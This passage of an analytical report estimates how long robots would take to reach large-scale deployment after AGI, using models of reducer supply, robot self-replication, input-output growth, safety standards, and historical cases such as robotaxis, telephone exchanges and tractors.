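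Their second method gives a shorter time. New factories take six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, although American companies can refit a car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take around 40,000 people, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. That is a modest workforce for a product in such demand, so labour would not hold up production for long.

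The scarcest parts are reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. The humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers, four cycloidal ones and some smaller strain-wave gears. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. Either figure limits production to 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers bought every one. Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are much less scarce. Screws, torque sensors and encoders, which measure a joint's position, would run short only when output reached the low millions.

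Suppliers' existing plans would roughly quadruple reducer output by 2030, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. A surge in demand might increase output 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million. Building factories would take much of 2028, leaving only about two years of fast growth. Denain and Rivière conclude that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is "clearly achievable", 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would require unusual luck.

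This explains why some accounts of the study quote 1.5 to 3 million robots and others 5 to 15 million. Its authors are confident that factories could reach the lower range after the surge. The higher range is only what the supply of reducers might allow, and its upper end is more than they consider plausible overall. Both ranges are yearly output, not robots at work.

The estimate also depends on robots having simple hands. Designs with very dexterous fingers could triple the number of reducers per robot, which would cut today's limit from 500,000 robots to fewer than 170,000. Denain and Rivière doubt that this would slow the first wave much, because warehouses and light manufacturing don't need full dexterity.

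Production of other kinds of robots could grow alongside that of humanoids. The study's wartime growth rates imply that output of mature products such as robotic arms could double every 10 to 16 months. Annual output of arms would then rise from 570,000 today to roughly 3 to 7 million after three years. The additional arms could matter as much as the humanoids for a growth threshold, which depends heavily on factory work.

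### When robots build robots

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that help make more robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar start from that possibility in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, which studies the consequences of advanced AI. They suppose that AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies, and estimate how long the stock of robots and other machinery would take to double with today's physical technology.

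Their first method treats American manufacturing as a machine for making more machinery:

Doubling time = value of physical capital ÷ value it produces in a year

In 2022, manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of capital, so they would take about two years to produce as much value as their capital is worth. (The note gives these figures in billions, evidently by mistake, but the ratio is the same.) Paying for human labour and waiting for factories to be finished would lengthen this time, while running the factories day and night would shorten it. Davidson and Hadshar then assume that superhuman AI management could make the same machinery two to four times as productive, which reduces their estimate to a year or less.

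Without that assumption about management, the estimate stays at about two years. The method also assumes all manufactured value could become new machinery, but a shampoo factory, for example, can't make gearboxes.

Their second method estimates how quickly a humanoid could earn the cost of another one. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive as the average worker would produce $240,000 of value a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for another in five months. If it worked the same hours at half human speed, it would produce $60,000 a year and need 20 months.

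Davidson and Hadshar think even the five-month estimate for the productive robot is too short. The $100,000 covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made the robot, because that factory will make robots for years. If the number of robots doubled every few months, investors would have to pay for new factories almost at once, and rushing construction would add to the cost. These costs raise the estimate to one or two years, but having AI do the work of engineers and managers brings it back down to about one year.

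The main text of the note puts the first doublings at around a year each. The appendix considers how the estimate applies to the real world and ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades". The difference adds up over several doublings. Going from 10 million robots to 320 million takes five doublings, which would take five years at one year each or 15 years at three years each.

Later doublings could be faster if robots get cheaper as factories make more of them, because each robot could then help build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on the experience of other industries, that the stock would double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled after three doublings of the stock, the expansion would take four years instead of five. The evidence is indirect, since the only estimate they found for robots came from ARK Invest, an investment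 firm that gave no raw data.

They also expect a period before this in which AI directs human workers. People might wear cameras and microphones and receive constant advice from an AI that can see the whole factory. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better individual work could double physical output, better-run firms could triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again, for a total of about tenfold. Each factor assumes that average workers and firms can come close to the best ones, which decades of management advice have not achieved. But even a much smaller gain would help build the first robot factories sooner. Because output could rise before many robots exist, a threshold based on output alone might be a poor sign that robots have arrived.

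### Changing what the economy makes

Binder addresses the shampoo problem with his input-output tables, which treat each industry separately. He calculates that once machines do all the work, an American-style economy could double its physical output about every year. That rate applies to an economy that already specialises in machinery, metals and construction. Today's economy produces mostly for consumers, so it would first have to expand the industries that make machines.

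A simpler calculation shows why this need not take decades. Let K be the machinery in a fully automated part of the economy. It reinvests everything it makes, so it grows at rate g, and the rest of the economy also puts a share s of its yearly output Y into it. Then

dK/dt = gK + sY, so K(t) = (sY ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

If each unit of yearly output needs κ units of machinery, the automated part is as large as the old economy when K = κY, which happens after

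T = (1 ÷ g) × ln(1 + gκ ÷ s)

T, the time the economy takes to double, is not very sensitive to s, the share of GDP invested, because s appears inside a logarithm. If investors put in 13% of GDP, about what Americans now invest in physical capital, the economy doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it takes about twelve.

Binder's full model divides the economy into 71 sectors. At every moment, a planner decides how much of each sector's capacity to use and which new machinery to build to achieve the fastest long-run growth. No sector can produce more than its equipment allows or use materials that other sectors have not made. The model assumes that people keep consuming at least as much as they do now. It also assumes that machines and chips replace all workers from the first day, and that each robot body costs $30,000.

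Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the economy makes little of them relative to what rapid growth requires. Energy, the slowest of the important sectors, takes 2.4 years to double its output if all equipment runs around the clock and new plants work immediately, or more than four years at today's operating hours. If equipment runs around the clock but new capital takes half a year to become productive and half of all output is reinvested, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. If only 30% is reinvested and the delay is one year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

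In a run of Binder's model with equipment operating around the clock, the number of robots passes 20 million around year four and reaches hundreds of millions by year eight. This run leaves out construction delays, so realistic dates would be somewhat later. Robots are a small part of what the economy has to make, and in the model, power stations and raw materials limit growth more than robot factories do.

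He compared his early robot numbers with the 5 to 15 million a year from Epoch AI's analysis of reducers and found them broadly similar. His numbers agree only with the upper part of that range. If output reaches 10 million a year three years after demand surges and doubles over the next year, about 20 million robots will exist at the end of year four. If it reaches only 2 million a year, the figure Denain and Rivière are confident about, there will be about 5 million robots.

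### When each clock starts

None of these models measures time from the arrival of AGI. The table gives each model's starting point and how long its growth would take to reach the same two stocks.

| Model | Clock starts when | 20 million robots | 320 million robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, car factories converted | Robots can truly substitute for workers | 4 years | 5½ years |
| Todd, two-fold growth | Same | 11 years | 15 years |
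| Denain and Rivière, 10 million a year after three years | Demand surges for robots that are capable and cheap | 4 years | 7½ years |
| Denain and Rivière, 2 million a year after three years | Same | 6 years | 10 years |
| Forethought, one-year doublings | AI controls robots as well as people control their bodies | 4 years | 8 years |
| Forethought, three-year doublings | Same | 13 years | 25 years |
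| Binder | Machines can do all work | 4 years | By about year 8 |

Only Binder's row comes directly from a published model. The figures in the other rows ignore the retirement of robots and depend on extra assumptions. Todd's assume that production starts at 10,000 robots a year, Denain and Rivière's that output doubles annually after the third year, and Forethought's that a million robots exist at the start and growth never speeds up. If 10 million robots existed at the start, Forethought's times to reach 320 million robots would fall to five and 15 years.

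The fast estimates agree fairly well, but they all assume that people will want as many robots as factories can make. Todd, like Denain and Rivière, also assumes that robots are already cheap, so both timelines start closer to cost parity than to capability. The full lag from AGI also includes the time it takes robots to become that cheap. If that takes three years and expansion takes four, the lag is seven years. Manufacturers could make up some of this time by building factories early, as some Chinese companies are already doing.

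### Parts, materials and repair

Making ten million humanoids a year would require 60 million planetary reducers and 40 million cycloidal ones, about twenty times what the world makes now. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could manage a large expansion because reducers are much easier to make than computer chips. Their tolerances are measured in micrometres instead of nanometres, and the factories don't need clean rooms. Chinese suppliers already accept low margins and work closely with the companies that assemble robots, so they can improve designs quickly. Unlimited demand would also end the standoff in which suppliers wait for large orders and customers wait for lower prices.

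Chips could be harder. New chip factories are slow to build and depend on specialised equipment, and a model with 71 sectors groups chips with other products, so it might miss a chip shortage. Binder argues that chips won't matter much largely because they are a small share of total output, but a part with a tiny share can still stop production if nothing can replace it, as with the reducers.

Raw materials look like less of a constraint. Mining is only about 1% of output in Binder's analysis, so even large increases in its cost hardly slow growth. Oil is the exception, because cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. He expects an economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power to take closer to two years than one to double.

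The robots would also need maintenance. If each of 320 million robots needed two four-hour repairs a year, the work would occupy about 1.3 million full-time technicians. That is few compared with the 400 million workers the robots would replace, but the technicians would need training, spare parts and depots near the customers. Agibot had made 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, and in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, it describes delivery networks and long-term maintenance as separate challenges from mass production. Robots could eventually do much of this repair work themselves.

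Short battery life increases the number of robots needed. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* identifies batteries as the main reason humanoids spend too much time idle, and expects deployments to remain pilots until robots can cover a shift. If a robot works 2,500 hours a year instead of 5,000, the same work takes twice as many robots, and factories whose output doubles every year need about one more year to supply them. This is probably one of the easier problems to solve, because workers could swap battery packs in minutes or robots could charge during planned breaks.

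### Safety rules for robots that can fall over

Cutting the power to an industrial arm usually makes it safe, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone. Existing safety standards mostly don't cover this danger. In a proposal for a new standard, BSI, the British standards body, notes that the rules for driverless trucks exclude robots that balance actively, the main rules for industrial robots leave out the risks of moving around, and the rules for service robots don't apply to factories. IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, also found that most standards assume a robot is either fixed in place or stable when it stands still, and considered better standards essential for moving beyond pilots.

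Humanoids pose a safety problem beyond balance. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in motion setting the standard for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Melonee Wise explains that warehouse robots stay safe by keeping their distance and stopping when a person comes too close. A humanoid is useful because it touches things, so it can't stay safe the same way.

The International Organization for Standardization is writing safety rules for self-balancing industrial robots, but the standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was still a committee draft in June 2026. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a parts supplier that takes part in the drafting. If the committee keeps to that timetable, the standard will be ready around the middle of 2028, half a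 year after the surge in demand that Denain and Rivière imagine. They expect manufacturers to spend much of 2028 building factories anyway, so waiting for the standard might not delay production much.

The timetable covers only writing the standard. Companies would still have to test their robots against it, and robots that work in homes would need other rules. Robots with a broad wheeled base avoid much of the difficulty because they stay upright without power. Safety certification might therefore affect the shape of the first millions of robots more than their timing.

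### Finding enough places for them to work

Making robots may already be easier than finding useful work for them. TechCentral.ie's *Chinese carmaker Xpeng to begin mass production of humanoid robot in 2027* describes a production line that can assemble a humanoid every 150 seconds. Running nonstop, it would make about 210,000 a year, four times Counterpoint's forecast for the whole world in 2026. Xpeng hopes to sell tens of thousands in 2027, so it apparently expects to use only part of that capacity. The first robots will work as sales assistants in its own shops.

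Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, a report for the trade publication DIGITIMES, argues that Chinese mass production has exceeded proven demand, and that the next test is whether robots can work reliably and cheaply enough to justify the scale. Some analysts are more optimistic, including Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, who told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that the industry had moved from demonstration orders and government-backed pilots to commercial use. Counterpoint's figures only partly support Wang's claim, since manufacturing and logistics bought less than a fifth of humanoids.

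Demand also depends on how many robots each workplace can use. At 100 robots per site, more than most carmakers now have, 320 million robots would need 3.2 million sites, and even at 1,000 per site they would need 320,000. A manufacturer that sells 10 million robots a year in groups of 100 must find 100,000 new sites every year, and someone must fit the robots into each one. So far there are few signs of workplaces that need thousands of humanoids, although Amazon uses huge numbers of simpler machines to move goods.

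The modellers would answer that demand is low now because robots can't do much. Todd thinks demand could quickly reach about a billion robots a year once they can replace people in physical jobs, but expects much less if their performance is "janky". If he is right, weak sales in 2026 are evidence about capability and cost, and little guide to how many robots people would buy after C and P. Binder's model doesn't depend on ordinary customers wanting that many, because most of its robots work in mines, factories and construction, where they make more machinery for each other.

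That still leaves open whether anyone would choose to build such an economy. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but not how likely it is. This seems fair, because the model assumes a planner who never builds the wrong factory or waits to see what competitors do. Its result is therefore closer to an upper limit on how fast production could grow with today's methods than to a forecast. Binder expects better technology to raise that limit.

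### Regulation and slow adoption

Safety demands, public opposition and the need for permission could also delay robots. Todd expects people to demand better-than-human safety in some jobs, as they do of self-driving cars, and says a backlash could keep robots out of many others. Timothy B. Lee estimates that reaching 100 million or a billion robots would take 10 to 20 years from a working prototype. He points to Waymo, which has working driving software but will still need years to build vehicles, obtain permission and spread to most taxis.

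Binder replies that regulation will slow robots without stopping them. If one American state bans them, investors can build in a neighboring state, and a country that refuses them will fall behind one that doesn't. This argument is stronger for thresholds based on world output than for national ones. Mining and robot manufacturing can move to a permissive country, so regulation in one place may barely affect when the world reaches a given output. But care homes have to stay near their residents, and if the threshold is a tenth of physical work in Germany, German rules could delay it for as long as voters support them.

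On slow adoption, he expects AGI workers to spread more like skilled labourers arriving in a country than like cars or trains, which needed roads and rails. Robots that can learn a job by themselves would need less preparation, but they would still have to be manufactured and delivered. He also argues that when nobody knows whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050, a few years of diffusion is a "rounding error". That holds for the calendar date on which robots reach scale, but not for the lag, because S − A counts only the years after AGI, whenever AGI comes. If robots would otherwise take six years to reach the threshold, three years of slow adoption would lengthen the lag by half.

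## How the three delays overlap, and how they fell out for earlier machines

The total lag, S − A, is the sum of C − A, P − C and S − P when all three refer to the same tasks and the same calendar. Published estimates seldom meet this condition. They usually give the time needed for one piece of work, such as improving the software, making robots cheaper or building factories, and companies can do several of these at once.

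Suppose the software needs three years of work after AGI, making robots cheap enough takes six years, and building factories and filling the orders takes five. One after another, these would take 14 years. But robot makers already sell robots for simple jobs, so they might start cutting costs two years before AGI. They might also start building factories two years after it. Counting from AGI, robots would then become capable in year 3 and cheap enough in year 4, and enough of them would be at work in year 7. The gaps from AGI to the first milestone and then between milestones are three years, one year and three years, which add up to seven.

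Starting early helps only if the work carries over. If capable robots turn out to need a new kind of hand, the years spent making the old hand cheaper are largely wasted. In her conversation with Lee, Cotra bases her relatively early date for self-sufficient AI partly on this kind of overlap, since companies are already trying to automate physical work and software in parallel.

### Easy jobs reach parity first

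C can't come after P for the same tasks, but easy tasks can reach cost parity years before robots can do the hard ones at all. The dates below are invented.

| Job | Capability | Cost parity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying goods | Year 0 | Year 1 | 1 year |
| Assembly | Year 2 | Year 6 | 4 years |
| Repair | Year 8 | Year 10 | 2 years |
| All three | Year 8 | Year 10 | 2 years |

A forecaster who measured the gap on assembly and added it to the date when robots can do all three jobs would put parity in year 12, two years too late. In general, the gap for a set of jobs can't be longer than the longest gap for any single job in it. The last job to reach parity does so at P and became possible no later than C, so its own gap is at least P − C.

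The deployment-scale date can come even earlier. If carrying goods is 15% of physical work and the threshold is 10%, robots could pass it in year 4, when they still can't repair anything. People would do the rest of the work. Lee notes that a simple robot can often do 90% of a task if somebody puts the box of parts next to it, and that it is cheaper and easier to repair than a humanoid.

S can also come before P for a single job if buyers don't care much about wages. An army might pay far more than a soldier's wage for a machine that clears mines, and a government might subsidise robots to build up an industry. Binder mentions that remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s. Wages didn't matter there because a person couldn't safely do the work.

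Companies can also build factories early. In 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had about 1,500 cars, according to CBT News' *Waymo will double its robotaxi fleet by 2026*. Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through US manufacturing* (2025) announced a plant near Phoenix that would fit the company's equipment to thousands more. Xpeng is taking a bigger risk of the same kind with its humanoid production line, which can apparently make far more robots than the company expects to sell at first.

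### How early robots speed up later ones

Motors and gears get cheaper as more are made, so selling robots for easy jobs lowers the cost of these parts for robots that will later do hard ones. This shortens P − C for the hard jobs, as long as enough people buy the early robots.

Suppose a company has made 1,000 robots, the next one costs $100,000, and each doubling of the total made cuts the cost by 20%. Customers with unusually expensive labour will pay the full cost at each stage, while everyone else waits for it to fall to $50,000. If the early customers buy enough to bring the total to 10,000 robots, the cost falls to about $48,000 and the others start buying. If they bring the total only to 5,000, the cost falls only to about $60,000 and sales stop.

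The company could get past this point by selling at a loss. Charging $50,000 for the next 3,600 robots would lose about $15 million, after which the price would cover the cost of making each robot. Investors could afford that, so production is more likely to stall when the difference in price is much larger, or when nobody knows how many customers would buy at the lower price.

Lee agrees that production costs fall predictably once output is rising steadily, but he worries about repairs. If a motor in the robot's elbow wears out after a week and the robot has to go back to the factory, a lower purchase price won't make it worth using.

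Robots at work also supply training data, which makes later robots more capable, as Physical Intelligence found with its laundry customer. This feedback brings C forward for jobs that robots can't yet do reliably. The data is especially useful for studying rare failures. A robot that does 1,000 jobs a day and fails once in 10,000 gives engineers one failure to study every ten days, while a thousand such robots give them a hundred a day.

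Building a humanoid to dance at a shopping centre lowers the cost of making the next one as much as building one to pack boxes, but the dancing robot provides little data about packing. Since a third of the humanoids shipped in early 2026 went into entertainment and performance, costs may be falling faster than useful data is accumulating. The data would matter less if AGI could learn a new job as quickly as a person.

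Fast progress can also put buyers off. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, a study of American farm tractors, include this effect in the cost of using a machine for a year:

Cost of a year's use = price now − (resale price next year ÷ (1 + interest rate))

If a $20,000 robot loses a third of its value to wear each year and interest is 5%, a year's use costs about $7,300 when the price of new robots stays the same. If the price of equally good new robots halves during the year, the old one's resale value halves with it, and a year's use costs about $13,700. An employer who would save $10,000 in that year should buy in the first case and wait in the second. If most employers wait, the price may not fall as expected.

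### When four earlier machines passed each date

The history of earlier machines offers evidence about the gaps between capability, parity and scale, but not about how soon robots will become capable after AGI. Manuelli and Seshadri cite a survey of 265 innovations, most of which took between 15 and 30 years to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual use. Hybrid corn took 4 to 12 years, and steam locomotives took 54. These figures exclude the time each innovation took to reach the first 10%.

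| Machine | Capability | Cost parity | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | October 2020, in a limited area | Unknown | About 15% of ride-hailing bookings in three American cities by June 2026 |
| Automatic telephone exchanges | 1889 for a basic version, about 1917 for one as good as operators | About 1917 in large cities, much later in small towns | 32% of AT&T's system by 1930, 60% by 1940, all of it by 1978 |
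| Farm tractors | By 1910 on some farms, the 1930s on many corn farms | Varied with wages and the quality of tractors | Mostly after 1940 |
| Sidewalk delivery robots | At least six years before Lee's interview | Unclear | Not yet |

### Robotaxis

Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in October 2020, as Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* recounts. This is a reasonable capability date for carrying passengers in a limited area, but not for driving in general, since Waymo points out that it rarely snows where its cars operate. By Waymo's calculation, its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than people driving the same distance in the same areas, and an American insurance institute found a similar reduction in an older and smaller sample.

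It is unclear whether robotaxis have reached cost parity. Alphabet reports Waymo's results together with those of other businesses, so outsiders can't tell what a ride costs Waymo. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *The Robotaxi Race Just Got Serious* says Waymo still isn't profitable and cites estimates of well over $100,000 for each of its older Jaguars. The new Ojai model reportedly costs about $38,000 before tariffs, plus less than $20,000 for the driving hardware.

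Cost parity with human drivers probably depends less on the price of the car than on what Waymo spends on remote assistance, cleaning, charging, repairs and engineering. Waymo has about 4,000 cars and gives about 500,000 paid rides a week, which is about 125 rides per car, or 32,500 over five years. A $100,000 Jaguar that lasts that long costs about $3 a ride, and an Ojai less than $2. A driver who earns $20 an hour and completes two rides an hour costs $10 a ride, before counting the driver's car. Waymo's losses don't rule out parity, because a company that is expanding quickly can lose money even if each ride is already cheaper than one with a driver.

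The figure of roughly 4,000 cars comes from Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. The fleet grew from 1,500 cars in May 2025 to 4,000 in October 2026, doubling about once a year. Stumpf relays a report from unnamed sources that Waymo wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, which would require doubling every six months.

Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By late October it served 15 American metropolitan areas (UA.News, *Waymo to add nearly 250 square miles to robotaxi service areas*). Most of its cars are in a few places. Bloomberg estimates that there are more than 1,200 in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in Denver (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

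The research firm YipitData estimates that Waymo took 15% of the value of ride-hailing bookings in San Francisco and Los Angeles in June 2026, and 16% in Phoenix, according to *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (2026). A forecaster whose threshold is a tenth of a city's ride-hailing would say that S has passed in all three of those leading cities.

A wage threshold is harder to judge. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) describes an analysis that found Los Angeles drivers have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived. Waymo may not be the only reason, and some of its rides replace bus journeys or are trips that nobody would otherwise have taken.

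The longest gap we can date is the six years from the first public rides to this modest scale, and Waymo still needs more of the factories and permits that Lee mentions. Investors are paying in the meantime. Semafor's *Robotaxi firms eye global expansion* (2026) reports a $16 billion funding round in February. Robotaxis may therefore have reached scale in a few cities before cost parity.

### Telephone exchanges

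Telephone companies once employed operators to connect each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1889, Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch that could do this. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919, and it replaced its last manual exchange only in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, investigate why the switch to automatic exchanges took nearly a century.

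The length of the early delay depends on the standard for C. A few small telephone companies used Strowger's system in rural exchanges where operators couldn't provide a 24-hour service, so it was capable of that job fairly early. In trials in the early 1900s, AT&T found that automatic equipment was neither cheaper nor better than operators. The machines didn't match operators on speed and accuracy until about 1917, and by then AT&T's engineers also expected them to save money in large cities. C and P therefore arrived almost together in the cities if C requires human performance, but P came nearly 30 years after C if the basic version counts.

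Replacing the operators was difficult partly because so much else depended on them. They timed calls and wrote billing tickets. Customers asked for an exchange by name, which nobody could dial until AT&T put letters next to the numbers. AT&T also had to replace handsets and directories, teach people to dial, and get regulators to approve new prices.

Feigenbaum and Gross model this with a task, such as switching, that is part of every activity in a firm. Automating the shared task saves α/2 per activity, and so does automating the rest of the activity. The firm saves a further β if both are manual or both are automated, because they then fit together. Starting from a cost of $1, with α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the cost per activity is

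- 80 cents if everything is manual
- 85 cents if only the shared task is automated
- 50 cents if everything is automated

In this example, automating switching alone would raise costs even if the machines were free. The usual hourly test for cost parity would not detect this.

The longest gap came after AT&T had solved these problems in the cities. The number of possible connections rises roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, so an exchange with 45,000 subscribers has about a billion and one with 2,000 has only 2 million. In Feigenbaum and Gross's simplest account, automation saves (c − c′)Q² ÷ 2, where Q is the number of subscribers and c and c′ are the costs per possible connection with operators and with machines. If the equipment costs F, it pays for itself when

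Q > √(2F ÷ (c − c′))

F ÷ (c − c′) would have to fall about 500-fold to lower this break-even size from 45,000 subscribers to 2,000. AT&T needed a smaller improvement because small exchanges need less equipment, but the record fits the general pattern. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least partly automated, compared with 7% of those outside the largest 500.

In the six decades after 1919, P arrived at different times in different places as the technology improved and towns grew, so the whole period was not one long wait between P and S. AT&T also learned from each conversion, so later exchanges could start with better methods.

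AT&T was a regulated monopoly, so it might be a poor guide to other firms. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that telephone automation took from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. State-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison makes American regulation a less likely explanation for the slow pace but provides little evidence about what would have happened under competition.

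### Tractors and delivery robots

American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and still had about 3 million in 1960. Tractors spread slowly until about 1940, although their real price in the 1920s was similar to that in the 1940s and 1950s. Many economists concluded that farmers were slow to buy a machine that would have paid for itself. One of them, Sally Clarke, estimated that for every corn-belt farmer who had bought a tractor by 1929, another should have but hadn't.

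Manuelli and Seshadri argue that farmers weren't slow to adopt tractors. Their index of tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Farming with horses took more labour, so horses remained competitive while wages were low. Real farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934, and doubled during the 1940s. For many farms, P must have moved further away in the early 1930s and then come much closer.

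To test this, they built a model in which farmers can rent any machine or animal and always choose the most profitable combination. Given actual prices, wages and tractor quality, the model closely reproduces the spread of tractors from 1910 to 1960. If wages are held at their 1910 level, it predicts about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. The shortfall is severe if tractor quality is held at its 1910 level. Holding the price of horses constant makes hardly any difference.

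The model has no gap between P and S, because farmers in it adopt tractors as soon as doing so is profitable. If the model is right, the longest gap was between C and P. On corn farms, some of the delay was in reaching C, since most early tractors couldn't replace horses there at any price, and a more versatile design arrived only around the 1930s.

This is good evidence that wages and quality mattered, but weaker evidence that nothing else did. Manuelli and Seshadri chose the model's parameters to match the numbers of tractors and horses in 1910 and 1960, so only the path in between tests the model. They also use five-year averages of prices and wages, which they acknowledge partly stands in for the cost of adjusting. The model also has horses disappearing faster after 1940 than they did, perhaps because farmers kept animals they already owned.

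Starship's sidewalk robots are a more recent example of a working machine that spread slowly. Lee saw them delivering lunch at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. He thought the hardware, a box on wheels that travels at four miles an hour, worked fine. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere.

Lee says he can't explain exactly why. He suspects that the robots needed more engineering to make them reliable and easy to repair, that people had to maintain them, and that delivering lunch isn't very profitable. These are mostly reasons why P might come long after C. But without figures for Starship's costs, we can't tell whether the robots were too expensive or were cheap enough and spread slowly anyway.

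### Which delays AGI would remove

AGI would help most where engineers were scarce, as in programming factory robots and in the laboratory work and field trials that took AT&T decades. If AGI can do engineering and learn new jobs, much of this work could go faster, though equipment would still need testing.

A general-purpose robot might also avoid the problem that AT&T had with its switches. If a machine could have done everything an operator did, including timing the calls and writing the tickets, AT&T could have put it at the switchboard without changing its numbering or billing. But the old switchboards would still have struggled with billions of connections. Robots that take over existing jobs might therefore spread quickly, with the larger gains from redesigning the work coming later.

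AGI would not automatically know what experienced workers know. Lee gives the example of chip factories, where thousands of people understand the quirks of particular machines and may never have written them down. Cotra expects that AI companies will train their systems on this knowledge because it is valuable, or that the systems will work it out by trial and error. Newman describes a similar problem in Am I Stronger Yet, quoting a radiology AI developer who complained that "every hospital is a snowflake". He thinks real AGI could handle such differences much as people do, but might still need on-the-job training. This training could take weeks or months at each site, although robots could presumably share what they learn.

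Existing equipment should delay robots less than it delayed tractors. Farmers had bought their horses, but employers have no purchase to write off when they replace workers. Manuelli and Seshadri also assume that a tractor's features stay the same for life, whereas a robot can get new software, so buyers have less reason to wait for a better model. A robot's hands and motors would still go out of date, and some older machines would need replacing or new controls before AI could run them.

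Robotaxis are probably the best guide to the delays that would remain, because Waymo's software already works well in the cities it serves. The company still needs time to get cars, depots and permission to operate, and its fleet has been doubling about once a year, which is close to Todd's slower scenario for robots. Robots in private factories might spread faster because they need less public permission than cars on city streets. They could easily spread more slowly in care homes and hospitals.

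Even if AGI solved every engineering problem, a fall in manual wages could delay robots, as it seems to have delayed tractors in the early 1930s.

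## What surveys and forecasting platforms ask

Another way to estimate the lag is to ask people when they expect each milestone. Thousands of AI researchers and amateur forecasters have answered such questions, but the best-known questions each cover a single event. Readers have to subtract one date from another to get a lag, and the result can be wrong even when both dates are sensible.

### Every task and every occupation

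AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reused almost all the questions from the two earlier rounds, making answers easier to compare over time. The main question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents must ignore anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and "think feasibility, not adoption".

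This is close to asking for P across all work, remote and physical, without S. It is stricter than P because the machines must be better and cheaper than people, whereas P requires only the same work at no greater cost. The machines must also be unaided, so robots that need even occasional remote supervision would fail the test, however little that supervision cost. The question doesn't specify a wage, so respondents may have different workers in mind.

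The answer also can't serve as A, because the question covers every task. An AI that could do all remote work but couldn't control a robot well enough to change a tyre would not qualify.

AI Impacts also asks about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) were surprised to find this date decades apart from the one for tasks, since occupations are made up of tasks. The table shows when the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance.

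| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first three rows come from the peer-reviewed version of Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). The last comes from a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, as reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The survey's 1,580 respondents answered about a year before robots did most of the chores on Benjie Holson's first list. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

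The gap between the 2042 forecast for tasks and the 2098 forecast for occupations may not reflect a lag in robotics. In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, Grace and colleagues say that the cause is unknown and point to differences in how the survey presented the questions. For example, only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They originally suggested two other possible explanations, which the peer-reviewed version omits. People may have thought of physical manipulation when they considered occupations but not when they considered tasks, or they may have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

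Other answers in the 2023 survey count against the robotics explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. If they had been thinking mainly of manual work, many would presumably have named plumbers or carpenters. The most common category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by scientists (77), health practitioners and technicians (56), managers (49), and people in arts, entertainment and media (39). Of these, only the health jobs are mostly hands-on. AI researchers may overestimate how hard their own work is to automate, but that would be a different explanation from robotics.

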